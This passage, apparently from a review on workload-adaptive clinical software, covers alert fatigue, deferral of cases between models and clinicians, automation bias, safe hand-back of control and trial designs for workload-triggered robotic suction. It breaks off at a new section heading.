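Clinicians often blame "alert fatigue" when they ignore software, but the term covers at least two mechanisms. They may receive more alerts than they can sort through, or they may stop noticing an alert after seeing it many times. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

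The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

If the first of those associations is causal, adding a reminder can slightly reduce the total number that a clinician accepts. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit, close to the median in the study, and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would cut the acceptance rate to 14%, or 0.56 accepted reminders per visit.

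Ancker and colleagues found little evidence that clinicians accept an alert less often as time passes. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

The study also found no effect of workload, but it measured workload as patients and visits per year. A yearly total can't distinguish a calm morning from an afternoon running an hour late, and a part-time doctor with few visits may be rushed in all of them. The study had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so it leaves open whether the same clinician accepts fewer alerts when busy, which is the relevant question for workload-responsive software.

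The finding about repeats is easier to use. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. A hospital could stop repeating most overridden drug alerts, except those for dangerous combinations, and lose very few that clinicians would have accepted. It should be more careful with reminders, because clinicians accepted about one in eight repeats after overriding the first. Moving repeated reminders to a list would keep them available without another pop-up.

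The timing of alerts matters even when workload is low. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. One participant wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back. This would not require an estimate of workload, and neither would a nausea message tied to a stage of the operation.

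### Passing a case to someone else

When one clinician is overloaded, software can send a case to another. A related problem in computer science, "learning to defer", is deciding which cases a model should handle and which it should pass to a person. The simplest methods give each case to whoever is most likely to get it right, which overloads one expert if that person is always the best choice.

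Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign a whole batch of cases together. The batch might be one day's work. Their method first estimates the probability that each available decision-maker would be right about each case, and then solves:

maximise Σᵢ Σₐ P(correct | xᵢ, a) × A(i, a)

subject to Σₐ A(i, a) = 1 for every case i, and Σᵢ A(i, a) ≤ H(a) for every person a

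A(i, a) is 1 if case i goes to decision-maker a and 0 otherwise, xᵢ is the information about the case, and H(a) is the number of cases that person a can take. Under the first condition, every case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and under the second, no person gets more cases than they can take.

An invented example shows how limiting the number of cases each doctor can take changes who should take which case. A consultant has a 95% chance of being right about case A and a 90% chance with case B. A trainee has a 90% chance with A and a 60% chance with B. Considered separately, both cases should go to the consultant. If each doctor can take only one, the consultant should take B and the trainee A, which gives an expected 1.80 correct decisions, compared with 1.55 the other way round. The trainee should take A because they are nearly as likely as the consultant to get it right, but much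 less likely to get B right.

The software applies the capacity limits only when it assigns cases, so a hospital could change the limits every shift without retraining anything. Alves and colleagues also weight errors by their seriousness, which matters in medicine because missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm. Their method reduced weighted errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives they tried. However, they tested it on synthetic bank account applications and nine simulated fraud analysts.

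Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, added tiredness. In their model, a person's accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls with the number of cases they have handled, ρ:

accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − mL)])

L is the length of the session, m is the point where accuracy falls fastest, and k sets how steep the fall is. In one example curve, accuracy peaks at 100%, falls to 85% once the person has handled cases equal to 37.5% of the session, and levels off near 70%. Each case the software passes to the person adds one to ρ, so sending them an easy case now makes them less accurate on a hard one later.

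The system outperformed earlier deferral methods that leave the same share of cases to the AI, but the people were again simulated. They never recovered during a session and tired only from their assigned cases, whereas real nurses also get tired from what happens away from the screen. Because ρ counts completed cases, it is closer to accumulated fatigue than to current workload.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), the system learns what each person or model is good at as the work proceeds, while keeping each within a long-run capacity limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) concerns a language model that can pass questions to overbooked experts. The penalty for passing a question to an expert depends on the current state of the system, as on a ward where one more case means a longer wait for everybody behind it.

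When every expert is at capacity, these systems leave the model to decide alone. This is troubling for a hospital, since the model may get a case because the staff are tired, whether or not it is good at such cases. A safer design would pass cases only between people and call in extra staff when nobody has room.

### Advice under time pressure

Software can also change when it gives advice, showing a recommendation with the case or only after the clinician has given a first answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared these two timings using puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and rules for choosing a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It gave a one-line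 reason for its recommendation.

In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with no timer and some with a timer set to a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Overreliance is how often they gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

| Advice | Accuracy, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Overreliance, no timer → timer |
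|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Without a timer, changing when the advice appeared made no significant difference. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster but followed significantly more bad advice. Their accuracy remained similar, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. In a hospital, a designer would have to consider how serious the AI's errors could be. Saving 14 seconds may justify some extra reliance if the bad advice is only second best, but not if it could kill someone.

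Some people consistently relied on the AI more than others. Under time pressure, these people were 70% accurate on hard puzzles when asked for their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 55% when the advice came first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the best response to a busy period may depend on the person as well as the workload.

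In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Once they had worked with the timer, they kept working in much the same way after it disappeared. If clinicians do the same, adaptive software that returns to normal as soon as workload drops may do so while they are still rushing.

The puzzle results may not apply to clinical care, because the puzzles involved aliens rather than patients and everything needed to solve them was on the screen. In Mastrianni and colleagues' simulated emergencies, clinicians often answered before the recommendation appeared, so advice that comes after a first answer may go unread.

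The system can also change the length of its explanations, and researchers have tried simplifying them when pupil size suggests a high load. The one-line reason in the alien puzzles was useful because people could check it against the symptoms. A busy clinician needs a reason like that ("potassium 6.8, rising since noon") more than a shortened general description of the model.

### Making a language model more or less forthcoming

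A language model can answer only the question a clinician asks, or it can add information the clinician didn't ask for. *BehaviorSFT* describes a way to train one model to do both. The researchers turned published case reports into questions with example answers, and began each answer with one of two markers. The reactive marker precedes a short answer limited to the question, while the proactive marker precedes an answer that may also point out an error, omission or risk. After training on these examples, the model picks a marker based on the context and writes the rest of the answer to match.

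For instance, the proactive marker is appropriate when a clinician asks whether a medication list is in order and the chart shows a prescription for a drug the patient is allergic to. A request for the latest vital signs calls for the reactive marker.

On tasks that called for initiative, a small open model scored 96.5 out of 100 with the markers and 95.0 after ordinary training on the same material. The gains were larger for spotting omissions (95.1 against 88.5) and predicting the next clinical step (91.7 against 84.8). The version with markers was slightly worse at checking care against accepted standards (93.3 against 94.8). When another language model graded the answers for safety, the version with markers scored 0.95 and the ordinary one 0.97. Instructing three commercial models to be reactive or proactive barely changed their combined score, though newer models may follow such an instruction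 better.

None of this responds to the clinician's workload, but it could, because the markers also work when something other than the model supplies them. A switching rule could insert the reactive marker whenever the clinician is overloaded. In the allergy example, that would be a serious mistake, because the busy doctor would get a concise answer about the list without the one fact that matters. Workload should change how briefly the model words a warning and how much minor advice it adds, while a separate check ensures that warnings of serious danger get through.

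### Fairness between patients

Two patients have the same 35% risk of deterioration. The first arrives on a quiet afternoon, when the alert threshold is 20%, so an alert goes out and a nurse comes within minutes. The second arrives that night, when the threshold has risen to 40%, so no alert goes out.

Busy hours are fairly common. In a study of 70,133 patient episodes at 15 Californian hospitals in 2008 and 2009, a third of patients admitted through the emergency department to a medical service arrived when more than 90% of intensive care beds were full. JournalFeed's *A Full ICU Doesn’t Change the Dispo* reproduces the study's abstract.

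A fixed threshold doesn't treat patients equally either. If the team on the invented ward answers 8 of its 20 alerts in random order, every patient on the list has a 40% chance of a visit, however ill they are. When there are too few staff, some patients will miss out under any rule, and the hospital can only choose how to decide which ones. Ranking at least bases that decision on how ill patients are, although the same patient may be fifth on a quiet day and fifteenth on a busy one.

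Ranking patients by risk can give a different order from ranking them by benefit, because the patient most likely to die may be beyond help, while someone further down the list needs only a litre of fluid. Ouyang, Argon and Ziya point out in *Allocation of ICU Beds in Periods of High Demand* that giving beds to the patients who could gain most is not necessarily right. One such patient might occupy a bed for weeks when it could have served several others.

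Hospitals can limit the unfairness by setting a risk level above which the software always alerts clinicians, even at busy times. They should also compare care and outcomes between patients with similar risks who arrived at busy and quiet times. If one ward or group of patients is mostly treated at busy times, the higher threshold will mainly affect them, even though the software doesn't use information about who they are.

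An adaptive threshold can also hide a staff shortage. On the invented ward, a manager who sees 8 alerts and 8 responses will think the team is coping. With the ranked list, the manager sees 20 alerts and 8 responses, and has a reason to ask for another nurse.

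## Keeping the clinician's checking intact

When software recommends a treatment or carries one out, the patient depends on the clinician to catch its mistakes. Raising the level of automation under high workload weakens that protection, because the software does the most when the clinician is least able to check it. For example, the software might order a nausea drug that doesn't suit the patient's heart rhythm. The anaesthetist would notice this on a quiet day but might miss it during a haemorrhage.

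Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. A clinician makes a commission error by accepting wrong output, such as an order for an unsuitable drug, and an omission error by missing a problem because the software didn't flag it.

### How much wrong advice gets through

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If clinicians working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

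Some experiments found much larger effects. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe a list of drugs for each of nine invented patients. Every list contained one dangerous mistake. The software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the mistake for another three, and missed the mistake but flagged a safe drug for the remaining three.

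| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous mistake | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the built-in drug reference. Many evidently didn't check, or checked and followed the software anyway.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to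 46% among very experienced ones.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and there were only 12 counted cases of harm from a pathologist adopting a wrong prediction. The results may differ from the mammography findings because the mammography researchers inserted errors deliberately, whereas the pathology trial used the model's real errors. A real model may fail mostly on slides that pathologists also find hard, so its wrong predictions would replace fewer correct judgements.

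Supporting citations can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with a language model. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, they resisted its answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

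A citation therefore gained 43 percentage points when the model was right and the physician wrong, and lost 57 when the reverse was true. On those figures, citations improve decisions overall only if the model is right in more than 57% of the disagreements where either it or the physician is right. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so those the model had already convinced may have been more likely to say it did.

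Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites another trial, in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong answers.

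### Whether being busy makes it worse

Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that influence automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) similarly reports that complacency, or poor monitoring of automation, occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Tasks compete in this way during a haemorrhage.

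In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, only six of them from health care, and found automation bias even among people with a single task. It typically appeared in diagnosis, when the software's output was hard to verify. They suggest that the mental load of the decision matters more than the number of tasks, although few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

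The prescribing experiment is one of the few direct tests in medicine of whether workload affects automation bias. Some cases included 17 pieces of information instead of six, and some students had to stop and calculate a dose partway through. Neither change affected automation bias. But students given wrong alerts missed 79% of the dangerous mistakes even in the easiest version, so harder versions had little room to raise that rate. A single interruption is also much less demanding than an emergency such as a torn vessel.

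Newer trials that gave participants wrong advice don't fill this gap. Mastrianni and colleagues had no unhurried group for comparison. Swaroop and colleagues did, and found that time pressure increased reliance on wrong advice, but their participants were solving puzzles about aliens. A designer should assume that high workload reduces checking, and treat the size of the effect in clinical work as unknown.

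Reducing the clinician's workload is harder than making the software's output easy to check. Suppose the nausea software prepares an order for a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm. To check the order, the anaesthetist needs the patient's latest ECG measurement. A busy anaesthetist won't look for it if it is two screens away, but can check it at a glance if it is next to the order.

Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that if no clinician would have time to assess what went into a recommendation, the software is replacing the decision, even if the vendor calls it support. The designer should therefore measure how long checking takes. If it takes 40 seconds and the anaesthetist has five, a level 3 recommendation works much like level 4, although the anaesthetist is still recorded as giving the order.

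### When unusual patients cause the overload

Automation can still help patients when clinicians check its advice poorly. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 5% of cases, and a busy clinician catches 40% of the wrong advice and accepts everything else. Then 3% of decisions are wrong. If the same busy clinician would get 8% wrong without the tool, patients are better off with it.

The calculation depends on the 5%, which is an average over all patients. A ward often becomes busy because a patient has an unexpected illness, and software may do badly with that same patient. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system can meet a case unlike those it learned from and make a confident mistake that a busy clinician doesn't question.

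The general rule is:

errors that get through = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that the clinician misses

| Patients in the busy period | Advice wrong | Wrong advice caught | Errors with the tool | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 40% | 3% | 8% |
| Unusual | 20% | 40% | 12% | 8% |

For the unusual patients, the tool raises errors by half. If clinicians still catch 40% of its mistakes, it stops helping once more than 13.3% of its advice is wrong. If 20% is wrong, clinicians with little time to check would have to catch more than 60% of the mistakes for the tool to help.

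The weak point in this argument is the 8% at the bottom right. Cases that the software gets wrong are probably harder for doctors too. If unaided clinicians got 15% of the unusual cases wrong, the tool's 12% would still be better. The comparison has to use the same patients for the tool and for unaided clinicians, and a vendor's overall accuracy doesn't show either error rate.

An overall average can also hide the problem. If one in five patients in busy periods is unusual, the average error rate with the tool is 4.8%, well below 8%. The tool would appear successful in a report on all busy periods, even though the unusual patients did worse than they would have without it.

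Before allowing a higher level of automation, the hospital should measure how often the software's advice is wrong during the high-workload periods that would trigger the change, and measure this separately for patients unlike those in the training data. It should also measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice, which requires tests with planted errors. High workload should not raise the level of automation if a patient's age, diagnosis or test results fall outside the range on which the software has performed well.

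### What happens when the automation fails

The example concerns single pieces of bad advice, but automation can also break down completely and leave the person to continue alone. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to find out how the amount of automation affects both ordinary performance and recovery from a breakdown. Most of the experiments were on students, and none were on clinical decisions.

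They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if an outcome rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no pattern.

| Outcome | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Rated workload | −0.24 |

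More automation improved routine work but made recovery worse. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. Six studies found lower workload with more automation, two found higher workload, and four found no relationship. Of the 11 studies on situation awareness, five found a loss and two found a gain.

The poor recovery probably happens because people stop following a task they no longer perform. An anaesthetist who chooses each dose has to know the patient's blood pressure and response to the last dose. If software chooses the doses for half an hour and then stops, the anaesthetist may not know either.

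The trade-off seemed sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that included this change, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with recovery fell to −0.90. The change occurs between levels 2 and 3 of the four-level scale, so a committee that worries only about software acting by itself may overlook the risk that begins when software chooses the action.

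The −0.90 is uncertain, however, because only two of the six experiments that crossed the line measured recovery, and members of Onnasch's own team ran both. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of the 18 studies reasonable but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with a complex system. An operating theatre is a complex system, so the size of the loss could be quite different there, but the pattern is still a good reason to test recovery at level 3.

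### What clinicians stop looking for

Software can also lead clinicians to do less on their own initiative, even when they correct many of its mistakes. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* with 18 medical students and recent graduates, whom they call clinicians. Participants had to find every medical term in a patient's notes and match it to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts.

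In one part of the study, most participants received notes with the easy terms already marked and labelled. These suggestions covered 76% of the terms that needed a label, and 85% of the suggested labels were correct. Participants could accept, change or delete each suggestion, and had to label the remaining terms themselves.

Participants accepted nearly all the correct suggestions and typically left 17% of the wrong labels unchanged. They also kept a third of the suggestions on text that the software shouldn't have marked. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten people accepted the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance.

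Performance suffered more on the remaining, harder terms, which the suggestions were meant to free people to concentrate on. The typical participant with suggestions marked 58% of them, compared with 74% for the typical participant without. Only three people worked without suggestions in this part, so the gap is uncertain, but those with suggestions also did worse than they had earlier, when nothing was filled in.

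In exit surveys, participants said they believed they had been thorough. Saadeh and colleagues mention a similar result from a 2023 study of diagnosis, in which clinicians denied that AI had misled them, although nearly half of their errors with AI were linked to being misled by it. Asking staff whether they still check the software is therefore a poor way to find out.

Marking suggestions as high or low confidence had no visible effect on whether participants corrected them. Skill at the task also did not predict who relied too much on the suggestions. One person accepted 58% of the wrong suggested labels despite above-average accuracy earlier in the study.

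For the nausea tool, the equivalent of a missing term is an allergy mentioned only in a free-text note. An anaesthetist who starts with a blank order may ask the patient or read the note, but one who starts with two drugs filled in may check only whether the doses look right. When the anaesthetist has time, the software could fill in routine details and leave the choice of drug blank. An overloaded anaesthetist may need the completed order, but the order should list what the software did not check, such as "free-text allergies not read".

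### Demanding attention under load

The designs in the previous sections require less of the clinician when workload is high. *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration* (Kadem and Al-Khazraji, 2025) proposes software that would also do this, giving detailed explanations in normal conditions and short, action-oriented ones under high load. But if the software detected signs that the clinician had stopped thinking about the advice, it would require more of the clinician.

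The response would grow in steps:

1. The software highlights the most important information.
2. It requires the clinician to do something active before continuing, a technique called cognitive forcing. An anaesthetist might have to enter the patient's heart-rhythm measurement before confirming a drug.
3. It pauses the automated process.
4. It withdraws completely or brings in another person.

Adaptive automation usually gives the software more authority when a clinician is struggling with the workload. Kadem and Al-Khazraji would instead take authority away if the difficulty seems to have stopped the clinician from checking. Their version directly addresses the central safety problem, because it prevents the software from acting freely when nobody is supervising it.

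Some evidence supports short explanations. Kadem and Al-Khazraji cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which a simple explanation of a hard task significantly reduced overreliance. Cognitive forcing can also reduce overreliance, but it may add mental load. The extra effort is intended when a clinician is bored on a quiet night, but it is one more demand on an anaesthetist managing a haemorrhage, who may enter any number just to close the box.

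Kadem and Al-Khazraji did not build their proposed system or try it on clinicians, and they recommend testing it in simulations before any clinical use. Early tests should examine whether sensors can recognise disengagement and what happens to the patient when the software withdraws.

### Whether sensors can tell the difference

Kadem and Al-Khazraji rely mainly on pupil size, which is hard to interpret in an operating theatre because the light keeps changing. By their own account, both very low and very high load can make a person disengage, and this deeper problem would remain even if the reading were perfect.

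Consider four anaesthetists who accept the same recommendation without opening the patient's data:

| State | What a workload sensor might show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Bored and no longer checking | Low load | A prompt to check |
| Calm because the advice is plainly right | Low load | Nothing |
| Overloaded but still following the patient | High load | Less to read, or another pair of hands |
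| Overwhelmed and no longer keeping up | High load, or a falling signal | Another anaesthetist |

The sensor can't distinguish a bored anaesthetist from a calm one. Its readings may also be similar for an overwhelmed anaesthetist and one with little to do, because brain activity can fall at very high workload. A prompt to check could help a bored anaesthetist but hinder an overwhelmed one.

There is evidence that people who fail to check may look relaxed. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) links errors in a prescribing task to less checking. The same group had previously found that students who missed a dangerous mistake reported lower mental load than those who caught it. A tool that treats low load as a sign of safety would have rated the students who missed the mistake as safer.

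Clinicians' actions are a more direct sign of checking. The record system can log whether a clinician opened the ECG before accepting a recommended drug, how long the recommendation was on the screen, and whether the clinician ever changes a recommendation. These signs can be misleading, since an anaesthetist who read the ECG five minutes ago has no reason to open it again, but a hospital can compare them with whether the clinician caught a known mistake.

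No published test appears to show that a system can tell overload from disengagement in working clinicians. Until one does, a signal of disengagement should trigger only responses that are safe even if the signal is wrong. These include highlighting the ECG measurement and asking a colleague to look in, but not locking the screen until the anaesthetist answers a question.

### Handing control back to a distracted person

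When a system withdraws its help, it hands work back to the user, and a driving-simulator experiment shows what can happen when the person taking over is distracted. In *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) asked 31 people to steer a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h. Six times during each drive, a beep told them to change a CD, and an eye tracker detected when they looked away from the road.

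Each participant drove in three conditions. In the manual condition, they always steered. In the backup condition, they steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, then software took over. In the forced condition, software steered while they watched the road and returned control to them after they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. Some real cars with partial automation also hand back control when the driver is inattentive, though this seems perverse.

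| Median result | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lane's centre, whole drive | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Same, only while the person steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from the lane's centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced condition had the best average over the whole drive because software steered for 76% of the time. While the person steered, it was significantly worse than both alternatives. Its largest errors were significantly worse than those in the backup condition, but not significantly different from those in manual driving. A hospital that judged a tool by average performance would have picked the version that returned control to a driver who was changing a CD.

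The threat of a hand-back did not keep drivers' eyes on the road either. Drivers in the forced condition seemed to look away slightly more than those who always steered. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they alone are driving.

Withdrawing help can therefore be dangerous in itself, which is a reason not to take the last step of Kadem and Al-Khazraji's sequence unless another person is ready to take over. The experiment doesn't prove that backup automation is safe, though. The software steered perfectly, so looking away had no bad consequences for the drivers it supported. In a hospital, looking away would sometimes have bad consequences, because the software would sometimes be wrong.

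During automated driving, the physical steering wheel was disconnected from the simulated one. When the driver regained control, the car's steering jumped to match the position of the physical wheel. An infusion pump could make a similar jump. If software has raised the rate of a blood-pressure drug from 5 to 12 millilitres an hour, and the pump returns to its last manual setting, the patient suddenly receives less than half the dose.

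The software also assumed that a driver was looking away whenever the tracker couldn't find the driver's eyes. In the backup condition, such a fault gives an attentive driver a few seconds of unnecessary help, but in the forced condition it takes help away when the driver isn't distracted. Designers should write the rule so that a sensor fault never makes the system return a task to the clinician.

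To hand back a clinical task safely while it is in progress, the software should announce the hand-back early and show the current setting, its recent changes and anything still unfinished. It should then keep the treatment steady until a named person accepts the task. If nobody accepts in time, it should call someone else and move to the safe state that the designers chose for that treatment. It should not start a hand-back because the clinician is overloaded or inattentive.

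### Losing track of the current level

Even a gentle change causes harm if the clinician doesn't know it has happened. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes people who lose track of what automation is and isn't handling and are unprepared when control returns to them. Emergencies and fatigue make this worse.

A patient can miss a drug because the anaesthetist wrongly believes that the software has ordered it. A patient can also get two doses if the anaesthetist thinks the software is at level 3 when it is at level 4, and orders a drug that it has already ordered. Frequent switching near a threshold makes both mistakes more likely.

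A coloured bar on the driving simulator's dashboard showed the level of automation. It was green when software steered, red when the person did, and yellow shortly before the person regained control. In the forced condition, yellow appeared only 0.75 seconds before the change, when the driver was already looking at the CD player rather than the dashboard. Three people called the bar annoying, useless or disruptive.

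An anaesthetist managing a haemorrhage may miss a status line on the monitor. Before the software hands a task back, it needs to alert them in a way that works wherever they are looking, such as with a short spoken message. It also needs an answer from them, because silence doesn't show that they heard the message.

The safest protection is to make confusion harmless where possible. The pharmacy system could reject a second order for the same nausea drug, whoever placed the first. The confirm button could have a different appearance and position at each level of automation, so that an anaesthetist doesn't press "accept" believing it means "cancel".

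| Hazard | Signs to look for | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians accept wrong advice | They accept within seconds without having seen the relevant data | Put the fact that decides the matter beside the advice, and lower the level if checking takes longer than staff have |
| Clinicians miss what the software leaves out | They add fewer findings or orders of their own than they did without the tool | Leave the key choice blank when time allows, and list what the software did not check |
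| Unusual patients cause both overload and bad advice | Advice is wrong more often in the periods that raise the level | Measure errors in those periods, and block a higher level for patients outside the tested range |
| Clinicians lose situation awareness | They can't give the current dose or trend after the software has been in charge | Keep them choosing the action when a failure would be serious, and practise taking over |
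| The software mistakes overload for disengagement | Prompts to check appear during emergencies | Limit the response to highlighting information or calling a colleague |
| Staff misjudge the current level | Orders are duplicated or missing after a change of level | Show who is responsible for the next step, and block duplicate orders |
| A hand-back reaches someone who isn't ready | Doses jump, or nobody attends to a task after its return | Hold the treatment steady until a named person accepts it |
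| A sensor fault triggers a hand-back | Control returns when a signal drops out | Treat a lost signal as "unknown", and never hand back a task because of it |

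## Testing whether the adaptation works and is safe

A tool can have an accurate workload estimator, a steady switching rule and careful hand-backs to the clinician, and still do no better than a simpler tool that never changes its level of automation. Testing the parts separately won't reveal this, so researchers need to compare the whole adaptive tool with the alternatives. In medicine, the closest thing to such a comparison is a set of small trials of a robotic suction tool.

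### The suction trials

During robotic surgery, the surgeon controls instruments inside the patient from a console. Pooled blood hides the wound until someone sucks it away. The robot that Barragan and colleagues used lets an operator control only two instrument arms at once, so an operator working alone has to stop sewing, press a pedal to take over the suction arm, clear the blood and switch back.

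Barragan and colleagues built an assistant that controls the suction arm. A camera program finds the largest pool of blood and the arm moves to its centre, but only when the Purdue workload classifier detects high workload. Students practised on one day. The next day, they passed a needle through a simulated body cavity as it filled with blood, once with the assistant and once with manual suction.

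| Average result | Manual suction | Suction triggered by workload | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 486 s | 334 s | below 0.01 |
| NASA-TLX score, out of 60 | 35 | 23 | below 0.001 |
| Workload index from the sensors, 0 to 1 | 0.585 | 0.527 | 0.14 |
| Switches between tools | 11.2 | 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Share of the picture showing blood | 13% | 14% | 0.57 |

The NASA-TLX score here is the sum of six ratings out of ten, so a drop of 12 is a large improvement, equivalent to about 20 points on the usual 100-point scale. But the workload index from the sensors did not differ significantly. Barragan and colleagues suggest that the suction arm sometimes blocked the students' view, which added to their work. The trial also had so few participants that it could have missed a real fall in workload.

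Students finished assisted runs sooner because they could keep sewing while the robot suctioned blood. The robot didn't save time by clearing blood faster, since the suction arm was active for roughly 100 seconds of an average assisted run and 87 seconds of a manual one.

Barragan and colleagues report 8 participants in their methods and 10 in their results, and a time saving of 152 seconds in one place and 162 in another. They don't say how they ordered the trial's two conditions. If manual suction came first, practice could explain part of the gain.

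Yang, Layadi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction for Robotic-assisted Surgical Settings*, tested workload-triggered suction on 15 participants. Yang, Barragan and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance*, tested it on nine new surgical trainees. In both trials, people performed better and reported less workload with workload-triggered suction than without it. The trainees' gaze and brain activity also suggested lower workload. Both articles describe a classifier with 77.9% accuracy built from ten people's data, so the trials probably used the same one and aren't fully independent.

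All three trials compared workload-triggered suction with no automatic suction. None tested the obvious alternative, a robot that clears blood whenever the camera detects it. The camera program already finds the blood, so this version would need no electrodes, eye tracker or calibration. It might have been even faster, since it wouldn't wait for the student to become overloaded, or it might have blocked the view more often. Johnson's pooled averages can't show which version is better either, because they include comparisons with manual work.

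### The arms a trial needs

Five comparison groups, or arms, would separate the explanations that the suction trials leave mixed together:

| Comparison arm | What it would be for the suction tool | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The surgeon does all the suction | Whether automation helps at all |
| Fixed low | The screen always outlines pooled blood, and the surgeon removes it | Whether a simpler aid is enough |
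| Fixed high | The robot removes blood whenever the camera sees it | Whether the level needs to change |
| User-controlled | The surgeon turns the robot's suction on and off with a pedal | Whether the system chooses better moments than the surgeon |
| Yoked control | The robot runs at times copied from another surgeon's adaptive session | Whether the timing matters, or only the amount of help |

A hospital that can afford only two arms should compare the adaptive tool with the best fixed one.

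The yoked control, in which the robot follows a schedule copied from another surgeon's session, needs the most care. If every surgeon gets the same scripted case, with bleeding at minutes 4 and 11, the copied schedule will mostly follow the bleeding too. The comparison then tests whether a surgeon's own workload adds anything to knowing when bleeding occurs. If each surgeon's case bleeds at different times, the yoked robot will often offer suction when there is nothing to remove, and an adaptive tool may beat it only by avoiding those useless offers.

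Yoked comparisons should also be run in a simulator, because it would be hard to justify giving software authority over a real patient's drugs at times copied from another operation.

### When researchers did control the timing

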